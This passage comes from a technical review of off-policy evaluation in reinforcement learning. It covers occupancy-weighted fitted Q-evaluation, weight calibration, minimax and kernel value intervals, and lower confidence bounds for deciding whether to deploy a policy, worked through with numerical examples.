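More data reduces the first term but not the second. With Bellman errors of up to 1, an average weight error of 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term alone allows an error of 1 in the value. If the error is that large, $K$ grows in proportion to $n$, which cancels the benefit of a longer log. The trajectory ratio does not have this problem, because the analyst computes it from known probabilities.

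### Good overlap and a correct value class are not enough

Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that sample-efficient evaluation can be impossible even when the visit-frequency ratio is bounded by a small number and the value class contains $Q^\pi$. In the worst case, every method therefore needs a further assumption, such as a class for the ratio. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) starts from this result.

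The true Q-function passes every test, but incorrect candidates are hard to rule out because they may also pass all the tests the analyst chooses. Good overlap ensures that some weighting of the log would reveal the error without being too noisy. But the analyst doesn't know which weighting that is, and a large state space has too many to try.

One possible further assumption is Bellman closure. Van der Laan and Kallus point out that this condition is awkward to satisfy, because adding functions to the class can break it unless the class also contains their Bellman updates. The alternative is to assume a class that contains the visit-frequency ratio. Adding functions to that class keeps the ratio in it, and the only drawback is a larger $\rho$ when the value class contains $Q^\pi$. Both assumptions concern an unknown process, so the analyst has to justify one of them from knowledge of the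 problem.

### Truncating large ratios

Some pairs may be so rare in the log that their visit-frequency ratios are very large. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (2024), Mehrabi and Wager truncate the estimated ratios inside a doubly robust estimate. The formula for the doubly robust error shows why the two ideas fit together. If the analyst replaces $w_\pi$ by the smaller of $w_\pi$ and a cap $c$, the resulting bias is

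$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\max(w_\pi - c,\, 0)\;\mathcal{B}^\pi q\right].$$

The cap introduces bias only at the pairs it affects, in proportion to the Bellman error of $q$ there. In the well-or-ill example, a cap of 2 affects only the first action in the well state and reduces the mean square from 1.76 to 1.30. The estimate would fall from 8.2 to 7.1 without a fitted Q-function, but the bias is only 0.11 with a fitted function whose Bellman error at that pair is 0.1.

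When the ratio has a heavy tail, the cap has to rise with the number of records $n$. Suppose the share of records with a ratio above $x$ falls as $x^{-1.5}$, so the mean square is infinite. The bias from a cap $c$ is then of order $c^{-0.5}$ and the standard error is of order $\sqrt{c^{0.5}/n}$. Setting them equal gives a cap of order $n^{2/3}$ and an error of order $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. This calculation assumes the analyst knows how heavy the tail is. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that it can be difficult to judge from the data how much bias a given cap introduces in exchange for lower variance.

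### Weighting a regression

The most common alternative to importance sampling is fitted Q-evaluation, which solves a series of regressions. From the current guess $Q_k$, the analyst computes the target $r + \gamma Q_k(s',\pi)$ for each record and fits the next guess to these targets. The procedure can diverge even when the regression's function class contains the true Q-function.

The reason is that the two parts of each update reduce error under different measures of distance. An exact Bellman update brings any two guesses closer together, as measured over the pairs that the target policy visits. Regression finds the closest function in the class, as measured over the logged pairs. Combining the two can move guesses further apart.

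In their 2025 paper, van der Laan and Kallus solve this by weighting each record in the regression. Let $d_\beta$ be the target policy's visit frequency with discount factor $\beta$, for runs that start from the logged states. The weight is $d_\beta(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. Since a fraction $\beta$ of the visits in $d_\beta$ come from one further step of the process, any function $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\left[\big(\mathbb{E}[g(s',\pi) \mid s,a]\big)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_\beta}\left[g(s,a)^2\right].$$

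A Bellman update multiplies the root-mean-square distance between two guesses by at most $\gamma/\sqrt{\beta}$, which follows from taking $g$ to be their difference. The weighted regression does not increase this distance if the class is closed and convex, so the whole update brings guesses closer together whenever $\beta > \gamma^2$. With $\beta = \gamma = 0.98$, the factor is 0.99. Convergence is then slow, and the limit's error can be up to about 100 times that of the best function in the class. If the class contains the true Q-function, the limit is exact. Ordinary neural networks do not form a convex class, so the proof does not cover them.

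In theory, exact weights remove the need for Bellman closure. Errors in estimated weights matter only where the function class fails to represent the Bellman update.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested the method on a version of CartPole that restarts after each failure. They drew 50 datasets of 25,000 transitions and ran the regression on each with and without learned weights, using the same function class and starting point. Learned weights reduced the mean absolute error in the value from 6.000 to 5.148, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction of 0.611 to 1.087. The weighted version did better in 44 of the 50 datasets, but about 86 per cent of the original error remained. Overlap was good, with a median effective sample size of 76 per cent of the log, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the method performs when a few records have most of the weight.

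### One weight for each record

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, do not try to learn the visit-frequency ratio at all. For problems with a fixed horizon $H$ and no discounting, they choose a separate number $\hat{w}_h^{(i)}$ for trajectory $i$ at each decision $h = 1, \dots, H$. Starting from weights of 1, they choose the weights for each decision to make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{w}_h^{(i)} f(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}) \quad\text{close to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{w}_{h-1}^{(i)} f(s_h^{(i)},\pi)$$

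for every function $f$ in the value class. The quantity on the right uses the previous weights and lets the target policy choose the next action. The largest remaining difference is the matching loss $\widehat{L}_h$. The value estimate is the sum of the weighted average rewards.

If the class contains $Q^\pi$, and the weights at each decision use only data up to that decision's action, the error is with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at most

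$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \widehat{L}_h + V_{\text{largest}}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2(H+1)/\alpha)}{n}}\;\sum_{h=0}^{H} \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\hat{w}_h^{(i)}\big)^2}.$$

The analyst can compute every term in the bound from the log. The size of the value class does not appear in it, because the proof needs the random errors in rewards and next states to average out only for the true Q-function, not for every candidate. In the running example with ten decisions and no discounting, the target policy's value is 8 and the behaviour policy's is 5. If the functions in the class depend only on the step and the action, the matching loss can be zero and the weights are close to 1.6 and 0.4. With 100,000 trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, the error is at most 1.4. When the bound holds, the lower limit is then at least 5.2, which is enough to show that the target policy is better.

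This guarantee requires only a correct value class, but it depends on the size of the weights, which can be large even with good overlap. It therefore does not contradict Foster and colleagues' result. With linear functions, Q-MMR gives the same estimate as fitted Q-evaluation. Li and Jiang explain that the weights can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the log covers every direction in the feature space. Bellman closure prevents this growth. Without it, the bound may be very wide, but the analyst can see the problem from its width.

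### Calibrating a fitted ratio

A fitted ratio may rank the pairs correctly but get the sizes wrong. Van der Laan and Kallus (2026) correct the sizes with an increasing function of the fitted ratio, chosen to make the flow equation hold for test functions that depend only on the corrected weight. They call this isotonic Bellman calibration. It can rescale or cap the weights without reversing the order of any two pairs.

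A weight can be perfectly calibrated and still be inaccurate. For example, a weight of 1 on every record makes no correction for the target policy, but it is perfectly calibrated because every test function of a constant weight is itself constant, so the flow equation holds automatically. The theorem in the paper bounds the error by the sum of two terms, divided by $1-\gamma$. The first is the calibration error, and the second, which calibration does not reduce, measures how well any function of the fitted weight could reproduce the true ratio.

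Their experiments fitted the ratio in four ways: minimax weight learning, two related methods called DualDICE and NeuralDICE, and fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation, which updates the ratio repeatedly using the flow equation. They included 960 paired comparisons on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots, and 160 on CartPole. The table gives the mean absolute error in the value, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to put it on the scale of one step's reward.

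| Method | D4RL, original | D4RL, calibrated | CartPole, original | CartPole, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.057 |

Calibration reduced the mean error across methods from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL and from 0.176 to 0.110 on CartPole. Almost three-quarters of the D4RL improvement comes from one of the twelve pairings of a log and a target policy, which had an error of 20.1 before calibration. Without that pairing, the mean falls from about 1.43 to 0.76. But the method that was most accurate before calibration became less accurate with it on both benchmarks, and on D4RL its uncalibrated version was at least as accurate as every calibrated method.

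The design also makes it hard to attribute the whole gain to calibration. The calibrated version took the median of ten models, each fitted to nine-tenths of the data, while the original was a single model fitted to all of it. Taking a median can itself remove extreme predictions. Comparing the calibrated version with the median of ten uncalibrated models would separate the two effects.

The results also depended on the effective sample size of the original weights. Calibration reduced the mean error by 81 per cent when the effective sample size was at least half the size of the log, and by 75 per cent when it was between a tenth and a half. Below a tenth, the error rose by 17 per cent. Calibration was least reliable where overlap was weakest, which is where an analyst most needs a better estimate.

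### When other methods do better

Plain regression is better when Bellman closure holds, because fitted Q-evaluation then converges without weights and unequal weights only reduce the effective sample size. For noisy weights, van der Laan and Kallus suggest a compromise of raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaling them. A power of 0 gives plain regression, and a power of 1 gives the fully weighted version.

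Trajectory ratios are the better choice when there are only a few decisions, particularly if the recorded state may be incomplete. Their variance is still manageable, and they need neither a function class for the ratio nor a Markov state. An analyst with a long log can therefore check the recorded state by comparing the average rewards that the two kinds of weight give at each of the first few steps, which should match apart from sampling noise. In the example of the drug that works only when given twice, trajectory ratios give 0.64 at the second step and visit-frequency ratios give 0.4. With 1,000 trajectories, the standard error of the trajectory-ratio estimate is about 0.035, so the difference would be easy to notice. The check can't detect omitted history that matters only later in the trajectory, or an unrecorded variable that affected the behaviour policy's choices, because the action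 probabilities are then wrong for both kinds of weight.

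## Value intervals when the weights or the value functions may be wrong

A doubly robust estimate is exact on average if either its weight or its Q-function is exact. If both are imperfect, the estimate is wrong and the analyst cannot tell by how much. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, turn the same formula into an interval by replacing the single weight with a class $\mathcal{W}$ of candidate weights and the single Q-function with a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of candidate Q-functions. With exact averages, the interval contains the target policy's value if $\mathcal{W}$ contains the true weight or $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the true Q-function.

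### Two ways to bracket the value

For a weight $w$ and a candidate $q$, let $L(w,q)$ be the candidate's starting value plus its weighted Bellman correction:

$$L(w,q) = \mathbb{E}[q(s_0,\pi)] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[w(s,a)\big(r + \gamma q(s',\pi) - q(s,a)\big)\right].$$

(The previous section used the letter $L$ for the violation of the flow equation. The new $L$ is that violation divided by $1-\gamma$, plus the weighted reward estimate $V_w$.)

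Because the formula is doubly robust, $L(w,Q^\pi) = V^\pi$ for every weight $w$, and $L(w_\pi,q) = V^\pi$ for every candidate $q$, where $w_\pi$ is the true visit-frequency ratio.

Suppose the analyst trusts the value class. Then $V^\pi$ is one of the numbers $L(w,q)$ that the candidates produce, whatever $w$ is, and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. A bad weight makes this range wide but not false. The analyst can therefore search the weight class for the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

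$$A_{\mathcal{Q}} = \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} L(w,q), \qquad B_{\mathcal{Q}} = \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} L(w,q).$$

An analyst who trusts the weight class instead can swap the roles. Any candidate $q$ then gives a valid range over the weights, and searching over candidates gives

$$A_{\mathcal{W}} = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} L(w,q), \qquad B_{\mathcal{W}} = \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} L(w,q).$$

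The upper limit $B_{\mathcal{Q}}$ and the lower limit $A_{\mathcal{W}}$ both minimise over weights and maximise over candidates, but in opposite orders. $L$ is linear in $w$ and in $q$, apart from constants. If both classes are also closed, bounded and convex (every mixture of two members is also a member), the order makes no difference, by the minimax theorem. Hence $B_{\mathcal{Q}} = A_{\mathcal{W}}$ and $B_{\mathcal{W}} = A_{\mathcal{Q}}$, so the two intervals have the same endpoints in reverse order. Jiang and Huang recommend computing both numbers and taking the smaller as the lower limit.

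### What a reversed interval means

Two pairs of theorems describe the intervals. The validity theorems imply that $A_{\mathcal{Q}} \le V^\pi \le B_{\mathcal{Q}}$ if $Q^\pi$ is in the value class or is a mixture of its members, and that the other interval is valid under the same condition on $w_\pi$ and the weight class. The tightness theorems limit the width. For the interval that trusts the value class,

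$$B_{\mathcal{Q}} - A_{\mathcal{Q}} \le 2 \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \left|L(w,q) - V_w\right|.$$

The quantity inside the bars is the scaled violation of the flow equation, which is zero for the true ratio. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains $w_\pi$, then $B_{\mathcal{Q}} \le A_{\mathcal{Q}}$. When both classes are right, both limits equal the policy's value.

The order of the limits can therefore show that a class is misspecified. If $A_{\mathcal{Q}} < B_{\mathcal{Q}}$, the weight class does not contain the true ratio. If $A_{\mathcal{Q}} > B_{\mathcal{Q}}$, the true Q-function is neither in the value class nor a mixture of its members. Jiang and Huang suggest using this order to decide which class to improve.

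For classes that are not convex, such as neural networks of a fixed size, the two intervals may differ. The reversed interval is then at least as narrow, but it requires the true function itself to be in the class. Jiang and Huang give a counterexample with three states and two candidate functions. In one state, one candidate is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the other is too low by $\varepsilon$. Their average equals the true function, but the lower end of the reversed interval is above the true value.

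### An example with two weights and two candidates

The running example with one state, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a value of 8 is small enough to work out by hand. Consider weights that average to one, with $u$ on the first action and $2-u$ on the second. The correct $u$ is 1.6. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a candidate rates the first action above the second. The correct $\Delta$ is $8.2 - 7.2 = 1$. Adding a constant to the candidate does not change $L$, because the weights average to one, and the formula reduces to

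$$L = 8\Delta + 5u(1-\Delta).$$

| Weight on the first action, $u$ | $\Delta = 0$ | $\Delta = 0.5$ | $\Delta = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 1.6 (correct) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Choosing two weights and two candidates at a time gives four cases:

| Weights | Candidates | $A_{\mathcal{Q}}$ | $B_{\mathcal{Q}}$ | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
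| 1 and 1.6 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 8 | 8 | exactly 8 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 7 | 9 | 7 to 9 |
| 1 and 1.6 | 0 and 0.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 to 8 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0 and 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 to 6.5 |

The correct gap is 1, the average of 0.5 and 1.5, so the value class is good enough in the first two cases. The interval shrinks to the true value, 8, when the correct weight is present, and runs from 7 to 9 when it is absent. In the third case, the limits come out reversed because both candidates understate the gap, but the true value is still inside the interval, at its edge, because the correct weight is present. In the fourth case, both classes are wrong and the interval excludes the true value. Allowing all mixtures of the two weights and of the two candidates gives the same limits in every case.

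Minimax weight learning, from Uehara and colleagues, also has an error bound that an analyst could use to form an interval. In the second case, the method would give a weight of 1.2, an estimated value of 6 and an error bound of 3, so the interval would be 3 to 9. Jiang and Huang prove that their interval is never wider than one formed this way. Theirs is narrower here because a single optimisation computes the estimate and its error together, and because an error in one direction does not widen the interval in the other.

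### States that the logs never reach

If the logs omit a state-action pair that the target policy uses, no weight class can contain the true ratio, so only the value class can make the interval valid. Jiang and Huang analyze the case of finitely many states where the logs contain unlimited data on some states and none on the others, and both classes contain every function within generous bounds. The interval's lower limit is then the policy's value if it received zero reward forever after reaching an unseen state, and the upper limit is its value if it received the largest possible reward forever after reaching one.

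The width therefore depends on how often and how early the policy enters unseen states. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, if a tenth of the runs first enter an unseen state at step 5, the interval has a width of $0.1 \times 0.9^5 \times 10 = 0.59$. Widening the interval is a sensible way to handle missing data, but this width comes from value functions that can differ freely from state to state, and a class that rich is practical only when there are few states.

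### Experiments on CartPole

Jiang and Huang tested the predictions on CartPole with $\gamma = 0.99$, using datasets of 200 trajectories of up to 1,000 steps and averaging over ten random seeds. They examined the interval calculated by assuming the weight class is correct. With a small neural network for the value candidates, its lower limit was below its upper limit. As the network grew, the limits crossed, as the theory predicts when the value class improves and the weight class stays the same.

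A second experiment varied the number of trajectories. The new interval was much shorter than the one implied by minimax Q-function learning, but with small samples it often missed the true value. The authors then drew 20 resampled datasets from each original dataset, computed an interval for each, and kept the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. This bootstrapped interval contained the true value every time and was only moderately longer. But the validity rates are averages over ten runs, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

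The difference in length is also hard to interpret. To keep the optimisation stable, Jiang and Huang scaled the weights to 25 times the mean of a correct ratio. The older method's interval lengthens in proportion to this scale, so a smaller scale would have shortened it. They say that a fair comparison would tune the scale. They also let the weights depend on the logged reward and next state. In a check on the taxi problem, which has 2,000 states and six actions, this shortcut widened the interval even when data were plentiful.

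### Keeping the constraints

Zanette and Wainwright compare these intervals with their own for the case where averages are exact. In that case, their programme finds the highest starting value among candidates whose weighted average Bellman error is exactly zero for every test function.

Let the test functions be the weights in $\mathcal{W}$. If a candidate $q$ satisfies the constraints, the correction in $L(w,q)$ is zero for every $w \in \mathcal{W}$, so $L(w,q)$ equals the candidate's starting value. The programme can then maximise $L(w,q)$ instead of the starting value without changing the answer. Dropping the constraints admits more candidates, which cannot lower the maximum. The constrained upper limit is therefore at most $\max_q L(w,q)$ for every $w \in \mathcal{W}$, and so at most $B_{\mathcal{Q}}$. The same argument applies to the lower limit.

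In the example, the constrained interval can be much narrower than the minimax interval. Suppose the weights are 1 and 1.2, both wrong, and the value class contains every candidate with a gap $\Delta$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a starting value between 0 and 10. The minimax interval is still 7 to 9. A candidate passes the first test only if its starting value is $5 + 3\Delta$, and the second only if it is $6 + 2\Delta$. Both conditions hold only when $\Delta = 1$ and the starting value is 8, so the constrained interval contains only the true value, 8.

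Two wrong weights are enough because the correct one is a combination of them: $1.6 = 3 \times 1.2 - 2 \times 1$. A candidate with zero average error under both weights has zero average error under every such combination. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier that can be as large as necessary, whereas Jiang and Huang's programme in effect fixes the multiplier at one. Zanette and Wainwright point out that adding all multiples of the test functions to the class would make its statistical complexity unbounded. Large multipliers also amplify noise. If the logs determine each of the two averages only to within 0.01, the starting value can be off by $10 \times (3+2) \times 0.01 = 0.5$ in either direction. The interval is then 7.5 to 8.5, still half as wide as the minimax one.

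The constrained programme requires weak realisability, meaning that some candidate must pass every test and have the correct starting value, but its weights can all be wrong. Jiang and Huang's interval $[A_{\mathcal{W}}, B_{\mathcal{W}}]$ instead requires the weight class to contain the true ratio, and is valid even if no candidate is correct. This difference explains an apparent contradiction that Zanette and Wainwright discuss. Minimising over weights and then maximising over candidates gives an upper limit in their programme but a lower limit in Jiang and Huang's.

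The constrained programme can also reveal the error in the fourth case. If every gap in the value class is between 0 and 0.5, no candidate should pass both tests. Noisy averages can make one pass anyway, as they did in the ten-decision example with constant candidates.

### Adding sampling error

Jiang and Huang's theorems leave out sampling error, so their intervals account only for error from wrong classes. An appendix shows how to add a margin for sampling error, but they describe this margin as typically too loose for practical use. In the running example, with candidate values up to 10, weights up to 1.6, 95 per cent confidence and 100,000 records, one term of the margin adds 8.5 to each side of the interval, although the possible values span only 10.

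Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, build the allowance for sampling error into a constrained programme. They use a kernel $k(x,\bar{x})$, a function that scores how similar two state-action pairs are. With $\delta_i(Q)$ for the temporal-difference error at record $i$, the kernel Bellman statistic is

$$\widehat{L}_k(Q) = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^n \sum_{j=1}^n \delta_i(Q)\, k(x_i,x_j)\, \delta_j(Q).$$

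The square root of the kernel loss is the largest weighted average of the temporal-difference errors over all test functions of norm at most one in the function space that the kernel generates, so one formula covers infinitely many tests. The loss also avoids most of the bias that comes from squaring temporal-difference errors, because the noise at two different records is independent and its product averages to zero. Only $n$ of the $n^2$ terms pair a record with itself and so keep the squared noise.

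The interval runs from the lowest to the highest starting value among the candidates whose statistic is below a threshold. The threshold only has to be high enough that the true Q-function passes with high probability. The method does not need the behaviour probabilities, but it requires bounded rewards and a value class that contains $Q^\pi$. The class consists of the functions in a second kernel's space whose norm is below a limit that the analyst chooses. An analyst who already has an estimated Q-function can centre the class on it, and then the estimate's error, rather than $Q^\pi$ itself, must be in that space with a norm below the limit.

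Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, sharpen the threshold. The 2020 threshold for $\widehat{L}_k$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the largest weighted average it permits shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$. The 2021 result limits the square root directly. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\sqrt{\widehat{L}_k(Q^\pi)} \le \varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{2c\log(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

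where $c$ is the largest possible value of $\delta(Q^\pi)^2\, k(x,x)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards and kernel at most 1, a failure probability of 0.1 and 100,000 records, the largest permitted weighted average falls from 2.1 to 0.15.

The 2021 theorem also makes weaker assumptions about the data. Given the past and the current state and action, the reward and next state must follow the true process, but the behaviour policy can be unknown and can change over time. The temporal-difference error of $Q^\pi$ at each step then has mean zero given everything before it, which is enough for the proof. Every transition counts as a data point, even if the log is one long trajectory. However, the theorem does not guarantee any particular interval width. For example, a log that repeats the same state-action pair $n$ times satisfies the assumption but provides almost no information about the rest of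 the process.

The 2021 paper computes its intervals by searching over weights, which connects it to Jiang and Huang's upper limit. Let $\widehat{L}(w,q)$ be their function with logged averages in place of exact ones. Whenever the bound on the true Q-function holds, every weight in the kernel's space satisfies

$$V^\pi \le \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \widehat{L}(w,q) + \frac{\varepsilon_n \|w\|}{1-\gamma},$$

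because the average of $w\,\delta(Q^\pi)$ over the log is at most $\varepsilon_n$ times the norm of $w$. The last term is the price of sampling noise, and it is higher for larger weights. If the search over weights stops early, the limit is looser but still valid. Stopping early in a search for the highest-valued candidate could produce an upper limit that is too low.

### Reported coverage and width

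The 2020 experiments by Feng and colleagues used a pendulum that the policy must keep upright and a puck that it must push up a valley, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a nominal failure probability of 0.1. With 20 episodes of 50 steps on the pendulum, the interval contained the true value, and it narrowed as the data grew. The plots show averages over 50 trials, so they do not establish how often individual intervals contained the true value. Feng and colleagues also deliberately widened the intervals by computing limits for several versions of the value class and keeping the most pessimistic. They note that using fewer features narrowed the intervals but increased the risk that the class omits the true Q-function.

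They compared their lower limit with one from importance sampling that caps large weighted returns. The importance-sampling limit was almost zero even with 2,000 episodes. In two of the three plots, however, they set the cap at $10^{-5}$ on a scale where returns run from 0 to 1. The average of the capped returns therefore could not exceed $10^{-5}$, so those two plots provide little evidence about importance sampling. Zanette and Wainwright criticize the 2020 paper for a different reason, which is that it proves the intervals valid but doesn't bound their width.

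CoinDICE (Dai and colleagues, 2020) adds confidence intervals to the DICE family of methods for learning visit-frequency ratios. According to Feng and colleagues (2021), it assumes independent, identically distributed records, and its coverage is guaranteed to approach the stated level only as the log grows. The kernel intervals, by contrast, have a guarantee at every sample size, provided the value class is right.

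### Which class to trust

Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove that proviso. The log cannot be used to distinguish $Q^\pi$ from any function that has the same temporal-difference errors on every record. Feng and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that such functions can have arbitrarily high or low starting values unless the log contains every state in which the process can start. With a continuous state space, a finite interval therefore always depends partly on the analyst's choice of function class. Feng and colleagues call the correctness of that choice an "un-checkable model assumption".

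With the 2021 paper's test, an analyst rejects a class of Q-functions if even its best candidate has a kernel Bellman statistic above the threshold. The test rejects a correct class with probability at most $\alpha$. A class that passes may still be wrong, since a wrong candidate may fit the log as well as the true Q-function does.

Jiang and Huang's two limits also don't show whether both classes are wrong. In the second and fourth cases of the example, the limits come in the usual order, so the analyst can correctly conclude that the weight class is wrong. If one of the two classes must be right, it is the value class, and the interval can be trusted. That conclusion holds for the interval of 7 to 9 but not for the interval of 6 to 6.5, which is narrower and looks more informative. Jiang and Huang leave open whether an interval could be valid when both classes are wrong, with a width that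 reflects both errors. Until someone finds one, the analyst needs outside evidence that one of the classes is right, such as clinical knowledge of how large the difference between two treatments could be.

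## Lower confidence bounds for deciding whether to deploy a policy

An analyst who knows the behaviour probabilities can avoid both function classes by using the trajectory ratio $W$. The deployment decision then depends on the mean of $n$ independent weighted returns, and standard inequalities limit how far a sample mean can be from the true mean. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) used this idea in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* to build a test for new policies, which they applied to online advertising.

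The decision rule is to deploy the target policy only if a lower confidence bound on its value exceeds a baseline, usually the value of the policy already in use. With a valid 95 per cent bound, a policy that falls short of the baseline has at most a 5 per cent chance of approval. The share of approved policies that fall short can be much higher than 5 per cent. For example, if only 5 of 100 proposed policies beat the baseline, a test that passes all 5 and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the other 95 approves about ten policies, and about half of them fall short.

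### How many trajectories a lower bound needs

In the running example with ten decisions, let the return $G$ be the share of decisions that take the first action. Returns then lie between 0 and 1, the target policy's value is 0.8 and the behaviour policy's is 0.5. The weighted return $X = WG$ lies between 0 and $W_{\max} = 1.6^{10} \approx 110$.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only this range. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

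$$V^\pi \ge \bar{X} - W_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average weighted return in the log. A margin of 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence requires $n = 110^2 \times \ln 20 / (2 \times 0.1^2)$, or about 1.8 million trajectories.

Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of the weighted return. The probability that $\bar{X}$ exceeds the true value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

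$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}W_{\max}\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

Because returns are at most 1, the variance is at most the mean square of $W$, which is 21.6. The same margin and confidence then require only about 15,000 trajectories.

The gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that any random quantity between 0 and 110 can have, $W_{\max}^2/4 \approx 3{,}000$. A weighted return with that variance would be 0 half the time and 110 the other half, so its mean would be 55. This is impossible when returns are at most 1, because the mean is then at most 1 too. That limit on the mean implies that the variance is at most 110. Using only this limit on the variance, Bernstein's inequality would require about 68,000 trajectories. The gap widens with longer horizons. With 20 decisions, the two requirements are 22 billion and 520,000 trajectories.

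In practice the analyst has to estimate the variance from the log. An inequality by Maurer and Pontil uses this estimate, but its range term is larger, $7W_{\max}\ln(2/\alpha)/(3(n-1))$, because the log may not contain the large values that contribute most of the variance.

### The truncation threshold

For long trajectories the range term is ruinous. Thomas and colleagues remove it by replacing each weighted return with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for a fixed threshold $c$. Cutting off the upper tail can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of $Y$ is also a lower bound on the mean of $X$. With the same threshold for every trajectory, their Theorem 1 says that with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

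$$V^\pi \ge \bar{Y} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2\,\widehat{\sigma}_Y^2\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\widehat{\sigma}_Y^2$ is the sample variance of the truncated returns. The largest possible ratio no longer appears. The full theorem also allows a different threshold for each trajectory, which is useful when several behaviour policies produced the log.

The table shows the bound for 10,000 trajectories of the running example, with the exact mean and variance in place of the sample ones.

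| Threshold, $c$ | Mean after truncation | 95 per cent lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 25 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 110 (no truncation) | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of −0.55 for the same data. If the baseline is 0.5, the policy is approved with a truncation threshold of 25 but not with a threshold of 6, because truncating at 6 removes too much of the mean. Truncation helps more when data are scarce. With 2,000 trajectories, the bound is 0.44 at a threshold of 25 and 0.06 without truncation. Both bounds are below the baseline, so the target policy is not approved even though it is much better than the baseline.

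The threshold must not depend on the returns used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a twentieth of the log to choose the threshold they predict will give the highest bound, then compute the bound from the rest. They call this scheme ad hoc, but a poor choice of threshold loosens the bound without making it invalid.

They compared four inequalities on mountain car, a simulated task with a horizon of 20 in which an underpowered car must drive up a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 trajectories was about 316. The sample mean was 0.191. Theorem 1 gave a lower bound of 0.154, and Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole distribution of the sample, gave 0.055. The untruncated bound with the estimated variance gave −129,703, and Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000.

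### The marketing experiment

The main application was a Fortune 50 company's website, with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to records of real visitors and used it to generate the experiment's logs. The simulator represents each visitor with 31 numbers. At each of 20 decisions, the policy chooses between two groups of advertisements. A click gives a reward of 1, and rewards are not discounted. Clicks are so rare that most trajectories contain none. The existing policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and a new policy from an in-house learning algorithm averaged about 0.086, or 12 per cent more.

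With 2 million trajectories from the existing policy, the 95 per cent lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just above the baseline. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed improvement might not justify the cost of deployment. With 3 million more, the bound rose to 0.0803. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The paper gives the result as 0.81, evidently a misprint for 0.081. By comparison, Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22.

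The approval at 2 million trajectories is fragile because the lower bound exceeds the baseline by only about 0.0005, and the baseline is an estimate. Thomas and colleagues estimated it from a million simulated visitors, so its standard error is about 0.0003 if clicks are roughly independent. An analyst who has to estimate the baseline should compare the new policy's lower bound with an upper bound on the baseline, and divide the 5 per cent failure probability between the two bounds.

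The simulator also satisfies the assumption that visitors will keep responding as they did when the log was made, but a real website may not. In a later paper, *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (2017), Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues call this assumption "typically false, particularly for digital marketing". If tastes change, the 95 per cent guarantee does not extend to future visitors.

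### Why a count of harms needs the opposite limit

Truncation is safe in the marketing experiment because a click is a benefit, and underestimating benefits makes approval less likely. When the outcome is a harm, the decision depends on an upper bound on the harm. Truncation also lowers the estimate of harm, which makes approval more likely.

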